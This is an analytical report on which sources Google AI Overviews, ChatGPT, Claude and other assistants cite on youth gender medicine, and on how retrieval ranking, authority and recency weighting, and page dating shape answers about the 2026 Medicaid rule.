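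In another of her examples, the overview cited eight sources for "is my child trans or confused", a wording that Google's autocomplete suggested. Six mostly supported children who identify as transgender. The other two were posts by the Christian organisations Focus on the Family and Unleash the Gospel, which oppose letting children identify their own gender. The Unleash the Gospel post recommended a therapist with a Christian perspective who would try to reverse the child's identification. The overview paraphrased this as advice to contact "a therapist who specializes in gender identity issues". This removed the religious language, which a parent would have noticed in the original post and could have used to judge the advice.

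### What Beers's evidence supports

Her essay is good evidence that in spring 2025 one Google product used sources linked to SEGM to answer a common question without describing the group. An overview that relies on a publisher with a known position, on either side, should name the publisher in the text.

She also argues that the overviews "manufacture doubt" about a consensus that detransition is rare. The searches alone don't establish this. The overview she quotes did describe the rate as low, so a reader would have seen the usual estimate along with the doubt. Whether the doubt is justified depends on the studies, not on who the publisher is. To judge that, a tester would need a systematic review that separates stopping treatment from regretting it, since a patient may do one without the other.

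Beers says openly that she applies the word "disinformation" to people whose views their scientific peers have rejected and whose values are opposed to transgender people's self-determination. The second criterion concerns values rather than accuracy, so a reader who doesn't share her values could accept all her observations about which pages Google cited and still reject the label.

The test also covered only one product, about 25 queries and a single period, and Google has changed its overviews since. None of the queries were about what the law allows a minor or what Medicaid covers.

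### How SEGM describes itself

SEGM describes itself as an international group of clinicians and researchers concerned about the quality of the evidence for treating young people with hormones and surgery. Its stated aim is safe, ethical, evidence-based care. By this account, it is a scientific society that raises doubts other societies have neglected.

Beers relies on the Southern Poverty Law Center's very different description of SEGM as a "key hub of anti-LGBTQ+ pseudoscience". The center is a US civil rights organisation that tracks what it considers hate and extremism.

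The two descriptions make SEGM hard to classify. If an advocacy source is one whose stated purpose is to expand or restrict access to these treatments, SEGM is not one by its own account, but its critics would say it is. An assistant can avoid classifying it by writing "SEGM, a group that questions the evidence for these treatments", which both sides could accept, and can add who paid for a study where that is known.

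SEGM's conclusions also have to be judged separately from its reputation. Reviewers for the English health service found the evidence on hormones for under-18s very weak, so an assistant would be wrong to reject every claim of weak evidence as SEGM's invention. It can cite the English reviews directly for that finding instead of using SEGM as a second-hand source.

### The Federalist's complaint

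Five months after Beers's essay, The Federalist, a conservative US magazine, complained that the same product leaned the other way. In *I Searched For Stories Of Trans Contagion*, a writer describes looking for testimonies from young people who had adopted a transgender identity "because it was cool". The article's premise is that young people often take up such identities under the influence of friends or social media, a process called social contagion.

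Google's overview rejected that premise and attributed it to "misunderstanding" and "misinformation". It said that gender identity "typically solidifies between ages 3 and 4" and stressed the importance of supporting a child. The writer objected to the conclusions and to the sources behind them, which included a Mayo Clinic article advising parents to show admiration for children's interests and a post by the Human Rights Campaign, a large US LGBTQ rights group.

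The citation for the line about misunderstanding seems to have been poor. According to The Federalist, it pointed to an ABC News report about a 12-year-old who had given a speech to a school board. A report of one child's views couldn't support a general statement about why young people identify as transgender, whichever side the statement favoured.

The rest of the complaint is harder to assess because the article doesn't give the exact query, so nobody can repeat the search. A Google representative asked for more details about it, and the magazine published before he answered. The writer also offers evidence for social contagion, chiefly a 2018 Brown University study in which, by parents' accounts, 87% of the young people had become dysphoric after friends did, after spending more time online, or both. The study didn't survey the young people themselves, so it is evidence of what some parents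 believe happened. The journal later published a correction that made this limit clearer. An overview could fairly have described the hypothesis as disputed and cited the study, which would have been more useful to this writer than a rebuttal.

Both complaints could be accurate. Beers asked how many people detransition and got sources that stress uncertainty, while the Federalist's writer asked for stories of peer pressure and got sources that reject the idea. Neither case shows that Google's overviews lean one way across the whole subject.

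Beers suggested that the word "confused" in a parent's query might have led Google to mirror the parent's scepticism. The Federalist's query was at least as sceptical, and the overview contradicted it. Two searches, months apart, can't settle whether mirroring happens, but they show that a loaded query doesn't always get a sympathetic answer.

### What Google cites on other subjects

Larger studies have measured which sources AI Overviews cite, but they did not focus on gender medicine. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026 and compared the sites the overviews cited with those on the first page of ordinary results. They used a new browser profile for each query so that past searches couldn't influence the results.

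Xu and colleagues compared quality using a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites in overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the ordinary results. Platforms where anyone can post, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 14.2% of citations in overviews and 41.4% of first-page results. An earlier study by Sinan Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's cruder measure of credibility may explain the difference.

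The results for health were better still. Only 10.7% of the citations came from open platforms, and the cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims. But half of the queries were about sport. Only 74 of the 278 health queries produced an overview, so even a dozen searches about gender medicine would have been a large share.

The credibility score is also a poor tool for this subject. It rates news sites, and about 40% of the citations in overviews had no score. Those citations could easily include a medical society, a legal tracker or a campaign group. A tester also couldn't use the score to find out whether two well-rated sites were on the same side of a dispute.

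Xu and colleagues counted 7,479 different sites in the overviews, more than half of which appeared only once in 40 days. The hundred most-cited sites accounted for just 57% of the citations, so a check limited to them would probably miss small organisations such as SEGM and TransActual.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) rated AI Overview and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, an "unacceptable risk" for children. Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, and its AI institute receives some funding from companies whose products it tests. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 tests on the two features between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old.

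In Common Sense Media's tests, researchers audited more than 2,100 citations. Open platforms supplied 29% of them, about twice the share that Xu and colleagues found. Only 30% of the citations in a typical answer came from high-quality sources, which the researchers defined as government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research. The gap between the two studies is probably due largely to their different questions. Common Sense Media's tests included many messages from children in distress, and forum posts are more likely to match those than a question about a football score. The 30% figure also depends on a strict definition of high-quality, which excludes good newspaper reports.

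On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office or a policy's current status, AI Overview was right 85% to 90% of the time. When a question contained a false assumption, it rejected the assumption only about half the time. Asked what the Kids Online Safety Act contained "when it was signed into law", it listed the bill's provisions, though no president had signed it. A parent's question about "the new federal ban" on youth gender medicine could lead to the same mistake, since neither House bill has become law.

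Answers are also unstable on topics other than gender medicine. When Common Sense Media repeated identical questions about history, 43% of the repeats differed in ways that mattered, such as accuracy or depth. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. In 33% of cases, the overview was inconsistent with the featured snippet (a passage Google copies from a single website) on the same page. Beers's two detransition queries therefore fit a wider pattern, and a single search is weak evidence of what other users saw.

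*Google's AI health summaries cite YouTube more than any medical source* (Jacobs) describes 50,807 health searches that the search marketing firm SE Ranking ran in German from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube was the most cited source in Google's AI summaries, with 4.43% of the citations. That small share was enough to lead because the other citations were spread over so many sites.

A YouTube link doesn't identify the video's publisher, which could be a hospital, a campaign group or one patient. Google said that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, but those 25 accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube citations. For a video on puberty blockers, a tester would need to record the channel and the date as well as the platform.

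### What ChatGPT and Claude cite

Researchers led by Erin Jacques at the City University of New York have published two studies of chatbots' health citations. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026), one researcher typed 100 common health questions into ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on 11 January 2026, each in its own chat, and asked for sources with links. The team dropped three broken links, which left 615 citations to classify.

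For *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations* (2026), Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues used software to send the full set of more than 3,000 questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026 and classified 10,038 citations. The table gives the share of citations from each type of publisher.

| Type of publisher | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| Government | 19.3% | 31.6% |
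| Professional associations | 8.6% | 28.4% (includes advocacy groups) |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| News | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| Websites of individual practices | 11.9% | None |

Both models relied heavily on a few sources. Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic supplied about 30% of ChatGPT's citations, and the Mayo Clinic alone supplied almost a quarter of Claude's. These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the products, because the researchers used different numbers of questions and accessed the models in different ways.

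The researchers count 75.7% of ChatGPT's citations and 97.8% of Claude's as coming from established institutions. On youth gender medicine, though, their categories would hide the most important distinction, which is between professional associations and advocacy groups. The Claude study puts both in one category and counts all of it as established, so a citation of the American College of Pediatricians would raise the "established" total as much as one of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

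The large share of government pages is also less reassuring here than it would be for a question about asthma, because a federal health page on this subject may be a restored copy of text that the department has since rejected.

Old pages are another problem. In the ChatGPT study, 40.7% of the cited pages dated from before 2020 or had no visible date. A page from 2018 can't describe a Medicaid rule that took effect in October 2026, though it can still be correct about a sprained ankle. If a page is undated, a tester can't quickly tell whether it covers the new rule.

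In the Claude study, the researchers inspected a sample of roughly 840 citations and found that 296 of the links were broken. Some of those pages may have moved, and the model may also have written some addresses from memory instead of retrieving them. If it did, the percentages describe which publishers it associates with health, not what a search would return. The researchers sampled commercial sites more heavily, so the sample's rate of broken links doesn't apply to all 10,038 citations.

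Perplexity, a search assistant, has been studied less. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots answer health queries* reports on a study by the firm Outcomes Rocket of 5,472 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity in August 2025. In that study, the chatbots most often cited "health media" such as Healthline and the Mayo Clinic. Jacques's team classifies the Mayo Clinic as a medical institution, so the two studies' results look more different than they are.

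### Newer audits and the gap that remains

The closest thing to a new audit of this subject comes from QueerAF, a British LGBTQ publisher, which put 168 questions about trans people to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Parsons, 2026, *Revealed*). The questions drew on themes its readers had suggested and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, politics and personal experience. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term, such as the Equality Act or the Cass Review.

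The project's researcher, Chloe Turner, argues that this framing treats trans lives as a matter for courts and clinics to decide. The 94% figure is a weak measure of that, because an answer counted if it used just one term. Someone who asks about the law on puberty blockers needs legal and medical terms. The criticism is stronger for the questions about history or personal experience, where a paragraph on the statutory definition of sex may be irrelevant.

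QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) reports that four in five answers were fully accurate on its own scale, and two-thirds contained nothing acutely harmful. This counts against the idea that chatbots mostly repeat hostile claims about trans people, particularly since QueerAF expected worse. The published figures cover wording and accuracy, not the sources the models cited, so they don't show where the answers came from.

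Research on related subjects gives some reason for concern. Salon (2026) reports that journalists at openDemocracy found chatbots "nudging" pregnant women towards anti-abortion resources. If that is right, chatbots can lead users to advocacy sources on another divisive medical subject. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* reports that when models mentioned screening guidelines, they often did so incorrectly or incompletely, whether or not the prompt mentioned an LGBTQ identity. One answer recommended freezing sperm for a transgender man, who would not produce any. An answer that cites the right medical body may therefore still misstate that body's advice.

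There is less evidence about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a February 2025 test of Grok and four other chatbots. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five topics, which included cancer and vaccines but not gender medicine. They judged half the answers inaccurate and incomplete.

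The direct evidence about sources on youth gender medicine consists of about 25 searches by Beers and one by a Federalist writer, all on Google in 2025. No published audit seems to have recorded which sources ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity or Grok cite when someone asks what care a state allows for minors or what Medicaid covers. Any percentage for how often AI cites advocacy groups on this subject would require a new study.

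## How ranking and source weighting change the answer

The people who build a search assistant can control which documents the model reads. That choice matters more for an assistant than for an ordinary search page, because fewer documents reach the user. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the first page of ordinary results had 10.3. An assistant will therefore probably leave out a rule ranked eighth, which someone using Google could still find.

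### How a search system scores a document

Most systems begin with text matching. They keep an index of which words appear on which pages, and score each page by the words it shares with the query. A common formula, BM25, accounts for how rare each word is, how often the page uses it and how long the page is. Rare words count for more, so a match on "puberty" raises a page's score more than a match on "children" does.

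Each time a search word is repeated, it adds less to a page's score. On a page of average length, with a typical setting of the formula, a word that appears f times adds its rarity multiplied by 2.2f/(f + 1.2). The multiplier is 1.0 for one appearance, about 1.4 for two and about 2.0 for ten, and it always stays below 2.2. Each appearance adds less in a long document, which can lower a federal rule's ranking unless the system splits the rule into passages. CMS's proposed version of the Medicaid rule, for example, filled 23 pages of the Federal Register.

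In keyword matching, a query word that is missing from a page adds nothing to the page's score, even if the page uses a synonym. Many systems therefore also compare meanings. A model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. A passage scores well if its embedding is close to the query's, even if the two share no words.

A second model then reorders the best matches, a step called reranking. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The language model reads a batch of passages, perhaps ten at a time, and puts them in order of relevance to the query. The batches overlap, so a good passage can move up from near the bottom of the list. But if the first stage sends only 100 passages to the reranker, the passage ranked 101st can't move up.

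Authority and recency are signals about the page itself, separate from how well it fits the question. Search engines have long estimated authority from links, giving a page more credit when well-linked pages point to it. Google also has criteria for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Recency comes from a date attached to the page. A builder can weight each signal and add up the results.

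Ease of reading may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that the sites AI engines cited tended to have simpler text and more clearly structured pages than those in ordinary search results. This correlation doesn't show that simpler text caused the citations. If it did, regulations would be at a disadvantage, because almost anything written about them is easier to read.

### The rule and the question use different words

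A parent might ask, "Does Medicaid cover gender-affirming care for minors?" The federal health department's official summary of the rule, CMS's *Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and CHIP Funding for Sex Rejecting Procedures* (2026), shares only one important word with that question, "Medicaid". It uses "sex-rejecting procedures" throughout, and "children" instead of "minors". Neither the summary nor the CMS press release (2026) contains the word "gender". The full rule presumably uses more of the public's words where it discusses comments, but the passages that state the requirement use CMS's term.

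Pages with no legal force match the question far better than the governing text does. The alert from Crowell & Moring describes a ban on using federal funds "to pay for gender-affirming care for children and youth". The Advocate (2026) reported the end of funding for "gender-affirming medical care for transgender young people". A campaign group's press release that used the same everyday phrase would also rank above the governing text at this stage.

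Embeddings should reduce the mismatch in wording but may not eliminate it. "Sex-rejecting procedures" was probably a rare phrase before the health department adopted it, so a model trained on older text has had little chance to learn that the phrase covers the same treatments as "gender-affirming care".

Some pages contain both vocabularies, so an assistant can find them with the parent's words and then search for the rule by its title. Rural Health Information Hub's *Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Funding* (2026) gives the rule's official title and describes the rule as covering "procedures identified as gender-affirming care". *CMS Finalizes Ban on Federal Funding for Gender Transition Care* (Kozminski, 2026) uses CMS's term alongside a third name, "gender transition care".

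Sending several queries, one in each vocabulary, is simpler. Naming the treatment also helps, because CMS's press release contains the term "puberty blockers", although the official summary doesn't.

A search in CMS's own words can return the proposed rule instead of the final one, because text matching can barely tell them apart. The proposal, which CMS published on 19 December 2025, has the same title and regulatory identifier (0938-AV73) as the final rule, and their file codes differ only in the last letter (CMS-2451-P for the proposal, CMS-2451-F for the final rule). Some families would get a different answer depending on which rule the assistant used. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the final rule, unlike the proposal, allows federal money for up to six months while patients taper off certain treatments. An assistant that read the proposal in November could have told a 16-year-old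 already taking testosterone that all federal money had stopped.

### A worked example of scoring

In this invented example, a parent asks on 5 December 2026 whether Medicaid will pay for a 15-year-old's puberty blockers, and the system finds three documents. Relevance and authority scores range from 0 to 1. The recency score is 0.5^(age in days/180), so it halves every 180 days. The final rule is 114 days old, so its recency score is 0.5^(114/180), or 0.645.

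| Document | Relevance | Authority | Age in days | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government explainer from 2022 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1,700 | 0.001 |
| Final Medicaid rule | 0.70 | 1.0 | 114 | 0.645 |
| Advocacy press release | 0.85 | 0.4 | 115 | 0.642 |

The next table gives the total scores under three weighting policies.

| Document | Relevance alone | 0.7 relevance, 0.3 authority | 0.5 relevance, 0.2 authority, 0.3 recency |
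|---|---|---|---|
| Government explainer from 2022 | 0.90 | 0.630 + 0.300 = 0.930 | 0.450 + 0.200 + 0.000 = 0.650 |
| Final Medicaid rule | 0.70 | 0.490 + 0.300 = 0.790 | 0.350 + 0.200 + 0.193 = 0.743 |
| Advocacy press release | 0.85 | 0.595 + 0.120 = 0.715 | 0.425 + 0.080 + 0.193 = 0.698 |

Ranking by relevance alone puts the explainer first and the rule last. A model that read only the top two documents would answer from a four-year-old leaflet and a campaign group's statement.

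Adding authority to the ranking moves the rule above the press release but leaves the explainer on top. Changing the balance between relevance and authority would not change that, because the explainer is more relevant than the rule and equally authoritative. A builder whose only adjustment is to favor government sites will keep serving the 2022 text.

Recency puts the rule first, and would do so even at a weight somewhat below 0.3. If relevance and authority keep their five-to-two ratio, any weight above about 0.18 is enough.

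The same policy fails in other cases, though. If the campaign group issues a new press release on the morning of the search, with the same relevance and authority as the old one, it scores 0.425 + 0.080 + 0.300 = 0.805 and ranks above the rule. Any such release less than 60 days old would also rank above it.

The rule also loses points as it ages, though it stays just as binding. If nothing else changed, the explainer would overtake it again in late May 2027, when the rule would be 285 days old. A longer half-life would postpone that date, but the system would also be slower to demote outdated pages.

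Scoring documents by recency is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether each one still applies. A system that removed superseded documents before scoring would drop the explainer and wouldn't penalise the rule for its age. The recency score also depends on which of a page's dates the software reads. If it used a "last reviewed" date of 5 November for the explainer, the explainer's score would rise to about 0.917, putting it back in first place.

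Recency is most useful for separating the proposed rule from the final rule. The two have the same relevance and authority, so they tie at 0.790 under the middle policy. When recency counts, the proposed rule, which is 351 days old, falls to 0.628, while the final rule falls only to 0.743.

### What models favour among the documents they read

The documents that remain after ranking don't all influence the answer equally. Researchers have measured which ones models tend to use, a tendency they call "preference."

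To test how dates affect ranking, Fang and colleagues had seven models rerank 100 passages per query, then added invented publication dates. The dates ran from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, a year apart. When the models ranked the dated passages, the average date in the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than before, depending on the model and the test collection. Because places were one year apart, a 4.8-year shift means that passages in the new top ten had originally ranked about five places lower, on average, than those in the old top ten.

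Part of that shift may be noise. The original top ten always had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer. A run with the same dates in random order would separate the effect of the dates from the effect of reshuffling.

Fang and colleagues' test with pairs is more convincing. They took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then dated the model's original choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. The smallest Llama model switched its choice in 25% of pairs, and the largest Qwen model in 9%. Larger models generally switched less often, so current ones may be less affected, but the newest model tested was from 2024. We also can't infer much from a 45-year gap about how a model would treat two documents published a day apart.

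Favoring newer pages would often help on this subject, since so many old pages are wrong, but it would hurt when an older document is still in force. For example, Tennessee's ban dates from 2023, so a report about last week's lawsuit against another state's law will always look newer.

The publisher's name can also affect which version of a fact a model picks. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that disagreed on one fact. They recorded how likely each model was to pick each version, first with no source named and then with invented sources attached. For example, if naming a government agency raised the probability of its version from 50% to 60%, they counted that as a 10-point preference. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and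 social media accounts.

That order would usually serve a family asking about the law, but it was easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media account's table twice and the government's once, every model favoured the social media version. Repeating the table moved the result by 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source. Crediting two accounts on a single table moved it by only 6 points. Repeated text affected the models' answers much more than the number of sources did.

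Duplicate claims arise naturally in press releases about the Medicaid rule. On 11 August 2026, HHS (2026) issued nearly the same release as CMS, which is part of HHS. The Pennsylvania Medical Society (PAMED) then repeated the list of possible harms almost word for word, attributing it to HHS. An assistant that retrieved all three pages would have three copies of one department's claim. Campaign groups on either side can also create duplicates when their member organisations repost a statement. A builder can reduce this duplication by grouping near-identical passages and passing on only the original.

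Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) labelled articles of identical meaning with the names of different real publishers and asked 12 models to choose the better one (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). The models' rankings of news outlets were strongly correlated wherever the preferences were strong, so checking one assistant's answer against another's may be a weaker test than it seems.

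Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Others depended on superficial details. One small OpenAI model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit a model's reliance on familiar names. They didn't test medical societies, but the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians would make a good test because their names are similar.

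A model can judge a passage relevant just because its wording is close to the question. Fang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Marwah Alaofi and others, in which copying a query into an unrelated passage was often enough for a model to label the passage highly relevant. A page headed "Does Medicaid cover gender-affirming care?" therefore has an advantage in text matching and may gain another when the model judges its relevance, even if the answer below the heading is wrong.

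### Curated and open search compared

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers drawn from a curated collection, a set of documents chosen and checked in advance, with answers drawn from open web search. The study took place before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

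Web search answered the question in 91.5% of the reviews, against 48.5% for the collection. Among the questions reviewers saw in both forms, web search answered 82 that the collection didn't, and the reverse happened 8 times. The collection did badly because nobody had updated its articles since 2013. When the collection lacked the material, the model usually replied that it didn't have enough information.

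Web search had broader coverage but lower source quality. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the curated ones. Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a curated article only as outdated. Most flags were also one person's judgement. Among answers that addressed the question, which allow a fairer comparison, 87% of the curated ones were fit to publish with minor edits, against 72% of the web ones.

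Web answers with a flagged source didn't differ significantly from the rest in whether they addressed the question or read well, so reviewers couldn't have found the poor sources from the prose alone.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* makes a stronger case for curation. In it, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the ratings that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to political claims. They scored the models with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong uses of a rating and missed ones, and counts all six ratings equally. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

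Built-in web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the curated summaries raised it by another 0.16. Gemini did worse with built-in search than without it.

Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the system placed the right summary among the first three results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. The 233% gain may therefore not carry over to a collection of statutes, which a model would still have to interpret. But the result suggests that a builder could get good results by storing dated reference answers that a person has already worked out from the statutes and court orders.

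The results of both studies depend on what the archives contained. PolitiFact's archive had the answer to every test question, while the Icelandic archive ended 13 years too early.

### Choosing a weighting policy

Three separate experiments found that prompt instructions have limited effect on how models use sources. In the Icelandic study, listing trusted sites in the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%. Schuster and colleagues told models that "simple repetition" shouldn't influence them, which weakened the effect of repetition but didn't remove it. Khan and colleagues had little success telling models to disregard their own preferences. A builder can also enforce a source policy with a filter that removes or reorders documents before the model reads them, which doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

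It makes sense to rank official sources first for questions about the law, because a summary can differ from the rule. Hall Render quotes the Medicaid rule's definition as covering attempts to align "a child's" body with an asserted identity, while AMCP's *CMS Issues Final Rule on Gender Affirming Care* (2026), from a society of managed care pharmacists, has "an individual's". The rule may contain both versions, or someone may have quoted the wrong text, and the only way to find out is to check the rule. Icelandic reviewers also complained in 15 of their 77 comments on web sources that an answer had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

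"Official" can wrongly be taken to mean any government website, which is why the scoring example gave the 2022 explainer full authority. A current official page can also mislead. CMS's summary of the binding Medicaid rule appears above a standard disclaimer that the database's contents "lack the force and effect of law", with exceptions. A model that received only those lines could tell a parent that the rule isn't binding. The policy works better if it favours the legal text that establishes the rule, whatever site hosts it.

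A curated collection suits the legal side of youth gender medicine because the number of governing documents is manageable. It would have to include the laws of the 27 states with restrictions, the federal rules, the main court orders and each state's Medicaid policy. The main difficulty is keeping it current. Michigan's reported position on Medicaid changed within about a month in autumn 2026, and a collection checked once a quarter could have missed the change.

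Whoever chooses the medical sources for a collection would bias every answer by leaving out either the Endocrine Society's guideline or the English evidence reviews. Einarsson and colleagues object to approved lists partly because a list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it. They suggest making a service's vetted articles available to its web search as well. An assistant on this subject could similarly try its collection first, search the web if that fails, and tell the user which it used.

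Taking equal numbers of sources from each side is useful when the parties disagree about values, because it prevents an answer built entirely from one side's pages. Checking sources one at a time can miss that problem, since each page may be acceptable alone. But a question about when a rule takes effect has no sides, and on other questions it is hard to sort sources into sides. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons, for example, advises against surgery before age 19 and also opposes criminal penalties for providing care. Equal numbers can also misrepresent the balance of opinion, as when an answer represents "paediatricians" with one page from the American Academy of Pediatrics and one from the far smaller American College of Pediatricians.

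Including equal numbers of sources from each side doesn't guarantee that both sides influence the answer equally, because models respond strongly to publishers' names and repeated text. Checking the finished answer for balance would be more direct. Einarsson and colleagues recommend adding balance to the criteria people use to review answers.

Exclusion lists are easy to enforce and suit sites that invent stories or impersonate others, but they are too broad for advocacy. A list that barred campaign groups would have removed Gender Justice's prompt report that it had lost in North Dakota. Excluding whole websites can also remove good pages with bad ones. The Icelandic news site Vísir drew eight flags, but every complaint of untrustworthiness was about opinion pieces by members of the public, not its newsroom's reporting. The HHS website has the same problem because it has hosted both the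 2022 fact sheet and the current rule.

Open search with labels keeps the coverage of the web and leaves more of the judgement to the user. The assistant might write "according to TransActual, a group that campaigns for access", so that readers know whose account it is. Labels can also be more specific than exclusion, which can only keep a source or drop it. But someone still has to write the labels, and the label for a group such as SEGM is in dispute. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether labels change what users believe or check. Labels also don't help a user whose assistant never retrieved the governing rule.

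For questions about law and coverage, the evidence supports using a maintained collection of governing texts and dated reference answers, with labelled web search as the fallback. This conclusion is inferred from related subjects, since neither study tested questions about youth gender medicine. For questions about medical evidence, no single ranking of publishers is adequate, because one of the most authoritative publishers is also involved in the dispute.

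### When the government is a party to the dispute

The US health department both writes the rule on Medicaid funding and campaigns against the treatments the rule covers. On 13 August 2026, the day the final rule appeared in the Federal Register, the department published a report titled "Wolves in White Coats" and used its subtitle to accuse doctors and hospitals of profiting from fraud. According to Hall Render, the report lists hundreds of providers that had billed for treating minors, and Secretary Kennedy referred the list to the department's inspector general. An assistant can state the referral as a fact and the fraud as the department's allegation.

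The two roles can meet in one document. The table takes four statements from the press release by CMS.

| Statement by CMS | How far CMS is an authority | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect on 13 October 2026 | Fully; CMS made the rule | The final rule, and any court order |
| Federal money continues for up to six months for children on hormone therapy | Fully, though the rule will have conditions that the release omits | The final rule |
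| The treatments can cause "altered brain development" | As one party to a scientific dispute | A systematic review of the particular treatment |
| Leading professional organisations are clarifying their positions | Second-hand | Each organisation's own statement |

The last statement shows that an official source can be accurate but incomplete. CMS names only the American Society of Plastic Surgeons and omits the American Academy of Pediatrics, which reaffirmed its support for access in February 2026.

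If a system gives each website a single authority score, a high score may lead the model to repeat the press release's claim about brain development as settled, while a low score may cause it to miss the effective date. Authority needs to depend on the question, perhaps 1.0 for CMS on what its rule requires and 0.4 for CMS on what the treatments do. With the weights from the third policy in the example, lowering authority from 1.0 to 0.4 reduces a document's score by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is more than the 0.045 gap there between the rule and the press release.

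One objection is that such a policy lets a software company discount an elected government's health department. The department has a review supporting its position, and English reviewers also found the evidence weak. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but add that interest groups can capture or lobby institutions and that no ranking of sources is right in every context. An assistant that scores the department lower on medical evidence should still report its view, but not as a substitute for the studies.

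The policy is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on who holds office. When the same department published its supportive fact sheet in 2022, it was an authority on what the federal government advised, but its claims about the treatments needed the same independent check as its claims do now. The same applies to a state that defends its ban in court or one that pays for the treatments with its own money.

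## Checking whether a source is still in force

Because a recency score favours new pages, it can rank a page written yesterday about a lapsed rule above a 2023 page that states a rule still in force. A date check tells them apart by testing whether each document describes the rules in force on the day of the question. The federal rule on Medicaid and CHIP money is a useful example because sources give at least four dates for it, and two of them are wrong.

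### The dates a page can carry

| Date | Question it answers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Published | When did the publisher release this text? | The rule may not bind yet, or may have changed since |
| Edited | When did someone last change the page? | The edit may have touched one sentence |
| Last reviewed | When did someone last record checking it? | The reviewer may have left old text standing |
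| Crawled | When did the search system store its copy? | A fresh copy of an old page is still an old page |
| Event described | When did the reported event happen? | A later event may have reversed it |
| Effective | From what day does the rule bind? | A court or agency can postpone or cancel that day |

Software that looks for a page's date can easily pick the wrong one. TIME published *Trump's New Medicaid Rule Targets Gender-Affirming Care for Minors* (Schneid, 2026) on 12 August 2026 and edited it about six hours later. In a version of the page apparently meant for AI agents, the headline is followed by an advertisement for a project management association that includes the line "Last updated: July 2026". A program that used the first "last updated" line it found would date the article to a month before the rule came out.

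Edit dates are hard to interpret even when they are correct. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *CMS plans to bar hospitals from Medicare and Medicaid participation* (2025) was published on 18 December 2025 and updated on 5 January 2026. According to a note, the update is in the final section and concerns a lawsuit. A model that received only the opening paragraphs would read text written in December under a January date.

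Relative dates are worse, because they are accurate only when the page is saved. A stored copy of a later HFMA article on the final Medicaid rule reads "Published 5 hours ago". The crawler saved it in August, so an assistant that reads the copy in December has to count back from the crawl date. Some pages also display a date unrelated to the article. *Federal Court Vacates Rule Excluding Gender-Affirming Care From ACA Essential Health Benefits* (Austin, 2026), a personal blog post dated 20 August, describes a ruling of 14 August, but the header at the top of the page reads 25 July.

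Some publishers update the same page for years. KFF first published its guide to the president's actions on LGBTQ health on 24 February 2025 and updates it as needed. Each entry's "date issued" is the date of the original action, and later litigation appears elsewhere in the entry. An entry dated January 2025 can therefore include news from 2026. A copy of the guide stored in July 2026 would be missing the August rule.

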